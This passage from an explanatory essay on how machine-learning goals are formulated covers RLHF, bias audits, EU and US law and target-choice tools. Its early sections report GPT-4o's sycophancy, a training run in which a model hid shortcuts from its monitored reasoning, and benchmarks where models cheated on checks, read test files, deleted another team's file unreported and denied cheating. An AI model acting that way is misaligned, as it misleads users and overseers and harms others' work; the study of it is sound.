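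Finally, developers limit how far the chatbot can move from the model they started with. The reward model has learned from answers much like that model's, so its scores for very unusual answers are little more than guesses. Developers therefore maximise

E[r(x, a)] − β · E[log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x))],

where π(a | x) is the probability that the new model gives answer a to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

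β also affects whose preferences count, though developers may think of it as a technical setting. If the starting model gave only the blunt and the reassuring answer, each half the time, then with β = 1 the ideal trained model gives the blunt answer 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1 it gives the blunt answer 98% of the time, so the answer the minority prefers almost disappears.

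In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a model drifts too far. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large one rose, peaked and then fell. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Real raters are less consistent than a reward model, so the experiment is better evidence of the pattern than of where the peak will come.

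### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

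Adding a reasonable reward can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, even if the other rewards stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.6 on a reward based on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, 1.30 to 1.25. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.7 to 1.6.

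OpenAI's tests had the same problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. But the trial couldn't show whether they liked it for the wrong reasons, which was the worry. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so their impressions were its only evidence against the favourable numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

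OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative, and it comes from the company itself. The update included several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### A penalty in the wrong place

A developer can choose a sensible reward and apply it to the wrong thing. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to look for misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcuts out of its reasoning, whether or not it stopped taking them.

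According to Google's figures, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

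The run was small and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The goal of fewer shortcuts was sound, but the computational procedure was flawed.

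### Is cheating a fault of formulation or of training?

The shortcuts are examples of *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking is hard to measure because the checks record it as a success. Researchers usually rely on people or other language models to spot it, and both can be wrong. Efroni instead plants loopholes in a set of coding tasks so that a program can record whenever a model uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, though models may treat natural ones differently.

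Cheating is common among current models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The rates vary widely, however. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary work when used as *agents*, which carry out tasks in several steps. It gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

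| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Neither is much reason to doubt the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

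Every model faced the same scenarios, so that gap must come from how developers built and trained the models, not from badly written tasks. But the scenarios may still explain why models cheat at all. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A competent new employee would have known to ask, even if the instruction didn't say to leave other teams' files alone. A person could blame the instruction for that omission, but no instruction can list everything such an employee knows.

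*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the effect of instructions by giving the same 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three differently worded sets of instructions. In each task, the model must find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and the automatic check accepts the flag however the model got it. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test's own files.

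Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and then adding a list of forbidden methods and a threat of automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. About three quarters of the cheating depended on how the task was worded. The rest is hard to attribute to a missing rule, since eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest wording. The instructions made cheating more common in four models, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

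These results don't clearly separate failures of formulation from failures of training, because training also involves formulating a reward. A model that ignores an explicit rule may have learned to do so because its training rewarded passing checks by any means. To distinguish a bad reward from a bad training method, researchers would have to vary the reward and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can seldom do this, because developers keep most details of their training private.

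The distinction matters less if a model learns more from a flawed reward than the particular trick being rewarded. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. Fixing the loophole would stop new models from learning to exploit it, but would not necessarily undo what existing models had learned.

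### Writing the goal down

Developers can also state the goal in a document that describes how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. People can read such a document and object to a specific sentence, which they can't do with a reward model made of billions of numbers.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to use a goal written in words to influence training. A language model receives two answers and a written principle, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices replace those of human raters when the aim is to make answers less harmful, and the rest of the procedure resembles ordinary preference training. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They said they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research.

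With this method, developers choose principles instead of raters, but a model has to interpret those principles. If the model wrongly rates confident-sounding answers as more honest, training will favour those answers, even if the developers defined honesty carefully.

A document may also have too little influence on the reward. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic, two months before the GPT-4o update. The company had stated the right goal, but it trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and had no test for whether the model followed the rule.

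More detailed rules would not necessarily help. In the cybersecurity tests, forbidding a list of methods shifted some of the cheating to other methods. Broad principles avoid that weakness but leave more to judgement. Two careful raters applying a rule to be honest and kind could still disagree about what to tell someone who shares a clumsy poem written for a parent's funeral.

A written goal gives people grounds to challenge a favourable score. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the concerns rested on testers' impressions and user trials looked good.

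## Which methods and rules are meant to improve a formulation?

A written goal is useful only if somebody checks the system against it. Several guides explain how teams can check their own models, and some laws require part of this work. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) set out four steps in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, drawing on their work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. They call the intended outcome the *ideal target* and the target variable the *actual target*, and most of the procedure consists of comparing the two.

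### The four steps of the playbook

The organisation begins by listing every algorithm it uses or is developing. Obermeyer and colleagues include any number that informs somebody's decision, even a simple rule-based score. Staff may not think of such a tool as an algorithm, so the interviewer asks them open questions about their decisions, and the team searches databases for words like "score" and "risk". A senior executive is responsible for keeping the list up to date.

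Next, the team screens each algorithm by writing down its ideal target, its actual target and the risk that the difference between them will cause bias. The actual target can be hard to identify. In the playbook's main example, a team leader describes a "risk engine" that predicts risk, and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts medical costs over the next year. To find the ideal target, the team asks which decision the score informs. Here the decision is whom to enrol in a care programme, so the ideal target is care needs that extra help could address.

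| Algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the difference may cause bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs, and benefit from the programme | Total cost of care | Less money goes to Black patients with the same needs |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
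| Discharge from hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility is harder to manage on a low income |
| Clinic scheduling | Choosing to miss an appointment | Missing an appointment for any reason | Some people face more barriers to getting there |
| Preventive care | A new disease, such as heart failure | A code for the disease in a bill to the insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
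| Reading knee X-rays | Severity of arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on the X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk as high in all six rows of the table. The table is therefore a good list of warnings but gives little help with setting priorities, because it includes no proxy safe enough to leave alone.

The team then tests a high-risk algorithm with the comparison that exposed the bias in the cost model. For patients with similar scores, the team plots the average value of the ideal target separately for each group. An organisation that doesn't record race can estimate it from surnames and addresses, but these estimates work better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals. The team also runs the usual accuracy checks, but these can't replace the comparison because they use only the actual target.

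The test requires a measure of the ideal target, and the playbook recommends using several. To study emergency triage, its team asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes in the hospital's records. By that measure, the existing system caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. The team concentrated on missed emergencies because a quick assessment of somebody who turns out to be fine uses few resources. Selecting the wrong person matters more in a care programme with limited places, because it denies a place to somebody else.

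The main example shows how easily part of an ideal target can be left out. Its ideal target includes whether extra help would make a difference, but the team plots only measures of how sick people are, such as chronic conditions and blood pressure. A health plan could pass this test and still choose patients whom the programme can't help.

If the test reveals bias, the team retrains the model on a better label, collects new data or stops using the algorithm. One organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. A model trained on all its patients would have treated those without a test result as healthy, so the developers trained it only on tested patients. They then applied it to everyone and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predictions. The kits would supply some of the missing labels, but the organisation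 wouldn't learn which untested people had wrongly received low predictions unless it also sent some kits at random.

The last step is meant to prevent new problems. A permanent team schedules audits, gives staff a safe way to report concerns, and keeps a record of each algorithm. The record includes both targets and the model's performance on each, overall and for underserved groups.

The evidence for this procedure comes mostly from the people who wrote it. Retraining the cost model on chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients it selected, but that was a test on past records by researchers who already suspected the label was the problem. The test shows that a new label can change who gets help, but not that an organisation following the four steps would find the right label on its own. Obermeyer and colleagues also don't report how many of their partners changed an algorithm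 or whether patients became healthier as a result.

### What an industry guide asks for

The playbook mainly covers existing algorithms. Microsoft's *Envisioning and Problem Formulation* is a guide to the meetings data scientists hold with subject-matter experts before a project begins.

| Topic | The playbook | Microsoft's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The ideal target, based on the decision | A measurable objective in business terms |
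| Task | The actual target and how it differs from the ideal one | What the solution should do, and hypotheses to test |
| Success | How well scores match the ideal target in each group | A performance measure, and the minimum that would meet the objective |
| People to ask | Staff, outside experts, patients and affected communities | Stakeholders, subject-matter experts and end users |
| Harm | A rating of bias risk for every algorithm | Responsible-AI concerns, "if appropriate" |

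Microsoft includes some questions that the playbook doesn't emphasise: whether the problem needs machine learning at all, how people handle it now, how well that works, and whether a human expert could solve it with the available data. If an expert couldn't, the team probably needs more information. CarCorp could have asked an experienced loan officer to separate applicants with scores of 480 from those with 520 before its data scientist spent months trying.

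The guide's example is a clothing shop that wants a recommendation system to "improve sales". Microsoft suggests a more precise objective: to sell customers items that they would not have bought without the recommendation. This avoids the mistake in the CRISP-DM manual's catalogue example. However, the shop is unlikely to have data on how recommendations affect purchases before it has a recommendation system, so the guide accepts that the team will probably have to build the model from other data. One of its sample hypotheses is that the team can do better than random choice at predicting which items a customer is likely to buy. This hypothesis omits the condition "without the recommendation", so a model could satisfy it by recommending items that customers were already going to buy.

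Microsoft asks in its guide whether the performance measure fits the business objective. A health plan that wanted to reduce spending could truthfully answer yes for a model of medical costs. Only the guide's line about responsible AI might lead the plan to compare Black and White patients. Microsoft also calls listening to end users critical, but the end users of such a model are the nurses or managers who read the scores. Patients would join the discussion only if someone thought to invite them.

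### Involving the people affected

In 2020, Donald Martin and colleagues proposed *community-based system dynamics* as a way to include people whom developers usually leave out. System dynamics is the study of how causes feed back on one another. Before anyone chooses a target, people who have experienced the problem diagram it together. They write down the factors that matter and connect them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in the first factor tends to raise the second, and a minus sign means that it tends to lower the second. They then look for loops in the diagram.

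Members of group B in the invented health plan might draw this one:

barriers to care →(−) doctor visits →(+) recorded costs →(+) chance of extra support →(−) barriers to care.

Higher barriers mean fewer visits, so costs are lower and the plan is less likely to offer support that would reduce the barriers. A loop like this, with an even number of minus signs, is *reinforcing*, meaning that a change at any point leads to further change in the same direction. The diagram shows, before anyone has trained a model to predict costs, that they depend on access to care as well as on illness. Modellers can then put numbers on the arrows and simulate what would happen if, for example, the plan paid for transport.

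The result depends on who draws the diagram. People who can't take an afternoon off work to take part may have the most to say about barriers. A group can also be wrong about causes. Martin and colleagues argued for the method but didn't test whether teams that use it choose better targets than teams that don't.

Participation often begins too late to affect the target. In 2023, Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed recent projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They distinguished four levels of participation, in which developers consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the system. Most projects were closer to consultation. Participants commented on parts of a system that somebody else had planned, and they seldom decided what it was for or whether to build it. For example, a health plan could hold meetings about its enrolment letter without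 reconsidering whether to predict costs. The news-search tools designed with activists against feminicide are an exception, since the activists had defined the problem through their own work.

In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe a health plan whose ethics programme set up a committee of health-care providers, employers, policymakers and patients. The committee wrote a framework for people who use or buy algorithms. This gave patients a say in the rules for many systems, though not necessarily in the target of any one of them. Obermeyer and colleagues don't report whether any algorithm changed.

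The *Situate AI Guidebook*, published by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in 2024, is for public agencies that are still deciding whether to build an AI system. It consists mainly of questions for leaders, developers, front-line workers and community advocates to discuss together. The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, social and legal issues, the limits of the data and models, and how the agency would govern the system. Kawakami and colleagues designed the guidebook with people from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups. This suggests the questions are relevant, but their design study didn't measure whether agencies make better decisions with the guidebook.

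The case for involving affected people in problem formulation rests on argument and examples. The argument is plausible because people without transport know things about missed appointments that billing records don't contain. Researchers could test it by giving several teams the same problem, letting only some work with affected people, and comparing each team's chosen target with a careful measure of the intended outcome.

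### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of this advice into a legal duty for providers of *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The duties depend on a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider means it to have. Providers can't freely redefine this purpose later, because their instructions, sales material and technical documents all count. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the technical documentation as one factor in assessing the purpose.

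Suppose a vendor advertises predictions of cost as predictions of health needs. If the product is high-risk, the vendor will have to justify its data for that purpose. If the vendor instead sells the same model as a forecast of spending, the target is much easier to defend, even if some hospitals then use the model to choose patients.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to address their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". In the vendor's case, the stated assumption would have to link costs to the need for care. Providers must also assess whether the data are suitable, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps in the data. For personal data, they must consider the original purpose of collection, which for hospital bills was payment.

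The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to state in their technical documentation the system's intended purpose, what it is "designed to optimise for", and the people they expect customers to use it on. They must also justify their main design choices and explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. A reader could reconstruct most of the formulation from this documentation. But these rules don't require a provider to try a different target or show that the chosen one is better than the alternatives.

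The Act is also vague about how much checking is enough. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested which flaws in training data do the most harm. They took seven datasets that fairness researchers often use and damaged the training data in controlled ways, removing members of a disadvantaged group in some versions and changing some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones in others. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation mattered less than people usually assume, and label bias could matter far more, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group.

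Wrong labels can bias a model more than missing records do. Suppose 400 of 1,000 borrowers in a group repaid their loans. If a lender loses half of the group's records at random, about 200 of the remaining 500 borrowers repaid, so the rate is still about 40%. If the lender keeps all the records but marks half of the repaid loans as unpaid, the recorded rate falls to 20%, and a model will learn that the group is riskier than it is. Underrepresentation can still do serious harm when a pattern differs between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. They work less well for Black patients, probably because their makers developed them mostly with White patients.

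Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased because they added no bias to them. This weakens the experiment, since one of the datasets is COMPAS, whose labels record rearrest. As a proof of concept, they also propose a *Data Bias Profile*, a set of measures that would document such flaws without information from outside the dataset. This would be convenient for a provider with a legal duty to look for bias, but the records don't contain the intended outcome, so any such measure of label bias depends on an assumption about what correct labels would look like.

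As of December 2026, the duties in Article 10 and Annex IV do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the documentation.

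Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage a private lender from correcting a bad target, because the correction might count as a significant change and bring the model under the Act.

Providers also lack detailed instructions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems has come out, on quality management. The others are still in development.

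Some of the July amendments could make it easier to find a bad target. They allow more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They also let public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. These bodies could then read what a provider wrote about its target and ask for evidence.

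### Less discriminatory alternatives in American law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 10, but its discrimination law can raise the same question. Under *disparate impact*, a practice can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. The person bringing the claim shows that the practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The organisation can answer that the practice serves a legitimate need, but it may still lose if a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve that need about as well.

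Obermeyer and colleagues compare choosing the wrong label to the use of a poor proxy in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. A prison system set a minimum height and weight for guards because the job took strength. The rule excluded many women, and the Court found it discriminatory. The prison system could have tested applicants' strength directly.

The search for an alternative has usually been narrower for machine learning. In 2020 the lender Upstart reached an agreement with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to investigate its model. The NAACP was concerned about the model's use of applicants' education, including the names of their colleges. As Black and colleagues recount, the investigators found a legally relevant gap between the approval rates of Black and White applicants. They then tried different combinations of features and found a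 model with a smaller gap. It predicted somewhat less well, and the law doesn't settle how much predictive performance a lender must give up. The search also took so long that Upstart had updated its model by the time the search ended.

Black and colleagues argue that investigators should search the whole process of building a model, including the choice of target. Comparing models with different targets also avoids a legal difficulty. The investigators in the Upstart case had rejected many fairness techniques because those techniques use race to adjust a model's decisions, but this comparison needs race only to measure the results.

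Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and rejects anyone it predicts will pay at least one instalment late. In group A, 10 people would pay late and 8 of them would never repay the loan. In group B, 20 would pay late, many because their wages are irregular, but only 8 would never repay. Even with a perfect model of late payment, the lender would reject 10 people from A and 20 from B. Choosing different features could narrow this gap only by making the model worse at predicting late payment. With a perfect model of whether people eventually repay, the lender would reject 8 from each group.

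Whether the second model is an equally good alternative depends on the target used to judge it. It misses 14 of the 30 late payers, so it looks much worse by the lender's original target, but it makes no mistakes about who repays. Before comparing test scores, a court or investigator would therefore have to decide what the lender legitimately needs to know. The lender could reasonably reply that chasing late payments costs money, but it could then put a price on lateness instead of treating it like a default.

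Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give these claims low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later rewrote Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule expressly eliminates disparate-impact claims and took effect on 21 July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

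Courts may overturn the credit rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents them. The NCLC also describes a separate case in the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate the rule.

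Disparate impact still applies elsewhere. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, so job applicants can sue without an agency's help. Lenders still faced liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to a Mondaq article about the new credit rule, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. A mortgage lender therefore still has good reason to look for alternatives, while a company that makes car or personal loans has less reason, depending on the state.

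The Mondaq article advises lenders to concentrate on intentional discrimination and "proxy discrimination", where a proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. Medical cost was a different kind of proxy because it stood in for need. Checking the features for proxies for race would not have revealed that problem.

### NIST's framework and Canada's questionnaire

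The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. In its "Map" function, the part closest to problem formulation, an organisation describes the system's purpose, setting and users, its assumptions, and the likely benefits and costs. The framework also calls for checks of construct validity. The organisation should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. The framework doesn't prescribe how good the evidence must be.

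Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy an automated decision system, and to publish the results. Departments must explain why they want to automate, which needs the system will meet and whether they have considered alternatives that don't involve automation. Their answers are scored, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human decision-maker. The level reflects how much harm a wrong decision could do, so a low-stakes system with a poorly chosen target can pass with few conditions.

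### Does writing it down improve the choice?

One objection to all these forms is that they record a choice without improving it. A provider can write that costs are supposed to measure need and that cost data is easy to obtain, then go on predicting costs. The forms may even make the target look more carefully chosen than it was.

The exercise that Black and colleagues set their graduate students gives some support to the objection. The students heard a 45-minute lecture on how design choices can cause harm, then had half an hour to discuss a system and write down its prediction task, a harm, and possible causes and remedies. One group described its task as assessing creditworthiness but did not identify a record that could serve as the label. In the group that chose organ transplants, some students wrote about who *should* receive an organ and others about who *would*. Several groups blamed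 "biased data" and suggested collecting more. If students trained in machine learning struggled with this, a professional team may also fail to state its target clearly on a form. However, the study had no comparison group with a more detailed form, and a real project would take much longer than half an hour.

The best argument for writing a claim down is that someone other than its author can then test it. For example, a hospital, regulator or journalist can check the claim "our data measure need" against patients' illnesses. This only works if they have access to the right data and some power to act on the result. The EU is giving more public bodies access to documents, while American agencies are abandoning one of their main reasons to request them.

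Naming the target on the form is easy, but the playbook also calls for the model's performance on the ideal target. A health plan reporting this for a cost model would have to write that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. Someone would have to sign the document containing that finding, though the plan could still keep the model.

A form does less to control when a team writes down its reasons. The AI Act requires the documentation before a system goes on the market, but the team may have chosen its target a year earlier and can write reasons to fit that choice. Guerdan and colleagues propose that a team record the intended outcome and its minimum standards before it sees any test scores, which leaves less room to fit the reasons afterwards.

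## Can software or AI systems formulate the problem?

Software can do some parts of problem formulation. It can search a list of candidate targets that people have drawn up, and a language model can turn a complete written description into a formal model. Deciding which question to ask is harder to automate, because there is usually no recorded right answer to check against. The standards a team sets in advance also matter more when software can train models for dozens of targets in minutes.

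### Why automated machine learning needs a target

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses the target Y that the user supplies. It searches many models for the rule f that minimises the average error between Y and f(X), without changing Y.

If the software could also change g, the rule that builds Y from the recorded outcomes, it would get the lowest error by choosing a target that is the same for everyone, such as "has a record at this hospital", which any model can predict perfectly. Banning constant targets wouldn't help much, because the software would then choose a target that is nearly as trivial, such as whether a patient will be over 50 next year. Something outside the data therefore has to tie Y to the intended outcome.

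A few tools help people choose a target. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed for this. Guo and colleagues also name two, but only Tempo is on both lists. Tempo lets a team build quick trial models and compare how they perform for different subgroups. Another tool, Exploratory Model Analysis, tries every possible target in a dataset and shows the user the results. The developers of both tools evaluated them through case studies, which can't show how quick feedback affects people's choices.

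### An experiment with 55 targets

Guo and colleagues tested this with 48 students who had all taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. Each played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one scenario, the office wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to offer tutoring to students whose academic performance had dropped.

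For each scenario, participants had ten yes-or-no survey answers to choose from. The mental health list ran from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently washing hands". A target could be a single answer or two answers joined by "or", which gives 10 + 45 = 55 candidates. For any candidate, the software trained a model and reported its *sensitivity*, the share of students with the label that the model correctly identified. Participants had up to 15 minutes to pick the target they thought most useful, considering both its sensitivity and its relevance to the goal. The researchers didn't tell them how to weigh the two.

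Some participants also saw an estimate of each target's relevance to the goal. A language model converted the descriptions of the target and the goal into two lists of numbers representing their meanings, and the relevance score measured how closely the lists matched. Each participant used two of the four interfaces, one per scenario, so 24 people used each interface.

| Interface | What participants saw |
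|---|---|
| Baseline | No list; they built targets themselves and saw each model's sensitivity |
| Performance First | All 55 targets, ranked by sensitivity |
| Relevance First | All 55 targets, ranked by estimated relevance, with sensitivity one click away |
| Pareto Front | Both scores, with the targets that offered the best trade-offs at the top |

A target offers one of the best trade-offs if no other target is at least as good on both scores and better on one. For example, a target with a relevance of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.65 is ruled out by one that scores 0.6 and 0.70, but not by one that scores 0.6 and 0.60.

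People who used the Baseline interface began with relevant targets and moved towards ones that were easier to predict. Guo and colleagues call this *performance bias*. With Relevance First, participants also looked for higher sensitivity, but they mostly stayed among targets with a relevance above 0.45. The table gives the differences between the final choices as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The last column uses relevance scores based on the participants' comparisons of pairs of targets instead of the language model's scores.

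| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance (language model) | Relevance (participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto Front against Baseline | −0.84 | +1.16 | +0.75 |
| Relevance First against Baseline | lower, size not reported | +1.14 | not reported |
| Pareto Front against Performance First | −1.13 | +1.34 | +0.84 |
| Relevance First against Performance First | −0.84 | +1.33 | +0.78 |

These are large effects. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 1.16 means that the average person using Pareto Front chose a more relevant target than about 88% of people using Baseline.

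Participants didn't seem to notice the drift. Whichever interface they used, they rated their final target "moderately relevant" and were about equally confident in it. One participant changed targets after seeing that other targets had higher sensitivity, and then thought of a reason why the new one might be relevant. A team that asked this participant to justify the choice would have heard a sensible argument, even though the participant had looked at the score first.

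Showing both scores may also save effort. People using Pareto Front looked at 8.5 different targets on average, compared with 14.8 for Baseline. They took 286 seconds instead of 402, although that difference could be due to chance. Of the 24 people who used Pareto Front, 18 preferred it to their other interface. But 18 of the 48 participants said that the system's rankings or ratings had biased their choices, and some doubted a choice of their own when the system gave it a low rating. A wrong relevance score could therefore steer people towards a bad target.

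### What could be wrong with the result

The language model's relevance score is a doubtful measure, because two of the interfaces displayed it. People who followed the score would score higher even if it were meaningless. The participants' own comparisons avoid much of this problem, and the effects are smaller by that measure. Both relevance interfaces still have a statistically significant advantage over Performance First, but the difference between Pareto Front and Baseline is no longer significant (p = 0.066), so the effect when people explore freely is less certain.

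The score agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with four other students was 0.44 for mental health and 0.64 for academic performance. The students' agreement with one another was 0.45 and 0.49. However, the score compares wording, so it can miss that a target sounds right but is wrong. "Cost of medical care" and "need for medical care" are similar phrases, so a tool like this might well have given a high relevance score to the target that put sicker Black patients behind healthier White ones.

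Guo and colleagues also built the conflict between relevance and sensitivity into the task. They chose mental health answers so that the more relevant ones were harder to predict. For the academic scenario, they reused the data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the least predictable answer. The experiment therefore shows what people do when the two goals conflict, but not how often they conflict in real projects. Professionals might also behave differently from students. Guo and colleagues expect experts to pay less attention to both scores because they have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful.

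Joining two answers with "or" can also raise sensitivity without improving the predictions. If 30% of students say yes to each of two unrelated questions, then 51% say yes to at least one, because 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. A model with no useful features gives every student the average probability. If it flags anyone above 50%, its sensitivity rises from 0 for either question alone, where it flags nobody, to 1 for the joined target, where it flags everybody.

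Useful features would make this jump smaller, and adjusting the threshold for each target could remove it. The experiment didn't separate this effect from real improvements in prediction, so some of the performance that participants pursued may have come from broader labels. The main finding still holds, because people chose differently across the four interfaces even though all of them offered the same 55 targets. A tool that reports only sensitivity favors vague targets. It should at least also show how many people each target covers and how many false alarms the model raises.

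### Turning a description into mathematics

Language models can also write the formal version of a problem from an ordinary description. This works best for *optimisation problems*, which ask for the best choice within stated limits. Suppose the owner of a workshop writes that a table earns $50 and takes four hours, and a chair earns $20 and takes two. The workshop has 40 hours, can sell at most eight tables and has promised a customer two chairs. If t is the number of tables and c the number of chairs, both whole numbers, the formal problem is

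maximise 50t + 20c, subject to 4t + 2c ≤ 40, t ≤ 8 and c ≥ 2.

A program called a solver then finds the best plan, which is eight tables and four chairs, for $480.

Researchers can test the translation by comparing the solver's result with a known answer. If the language model omits the limit on tables, the solver reports $490 and the test catches the mistake. If the model omits the requirement for the promised chairs, the solver still reports the correct $480, because the best plan includes four chairs anyway. This mistake shows up only with different numbers. With 32 hours, the correct plan is seven tables and two chairs, for $390, while the faulty version gives eight tables and no chairs, for $400. Testing each translation with several sets of numbers would catch more such errors.

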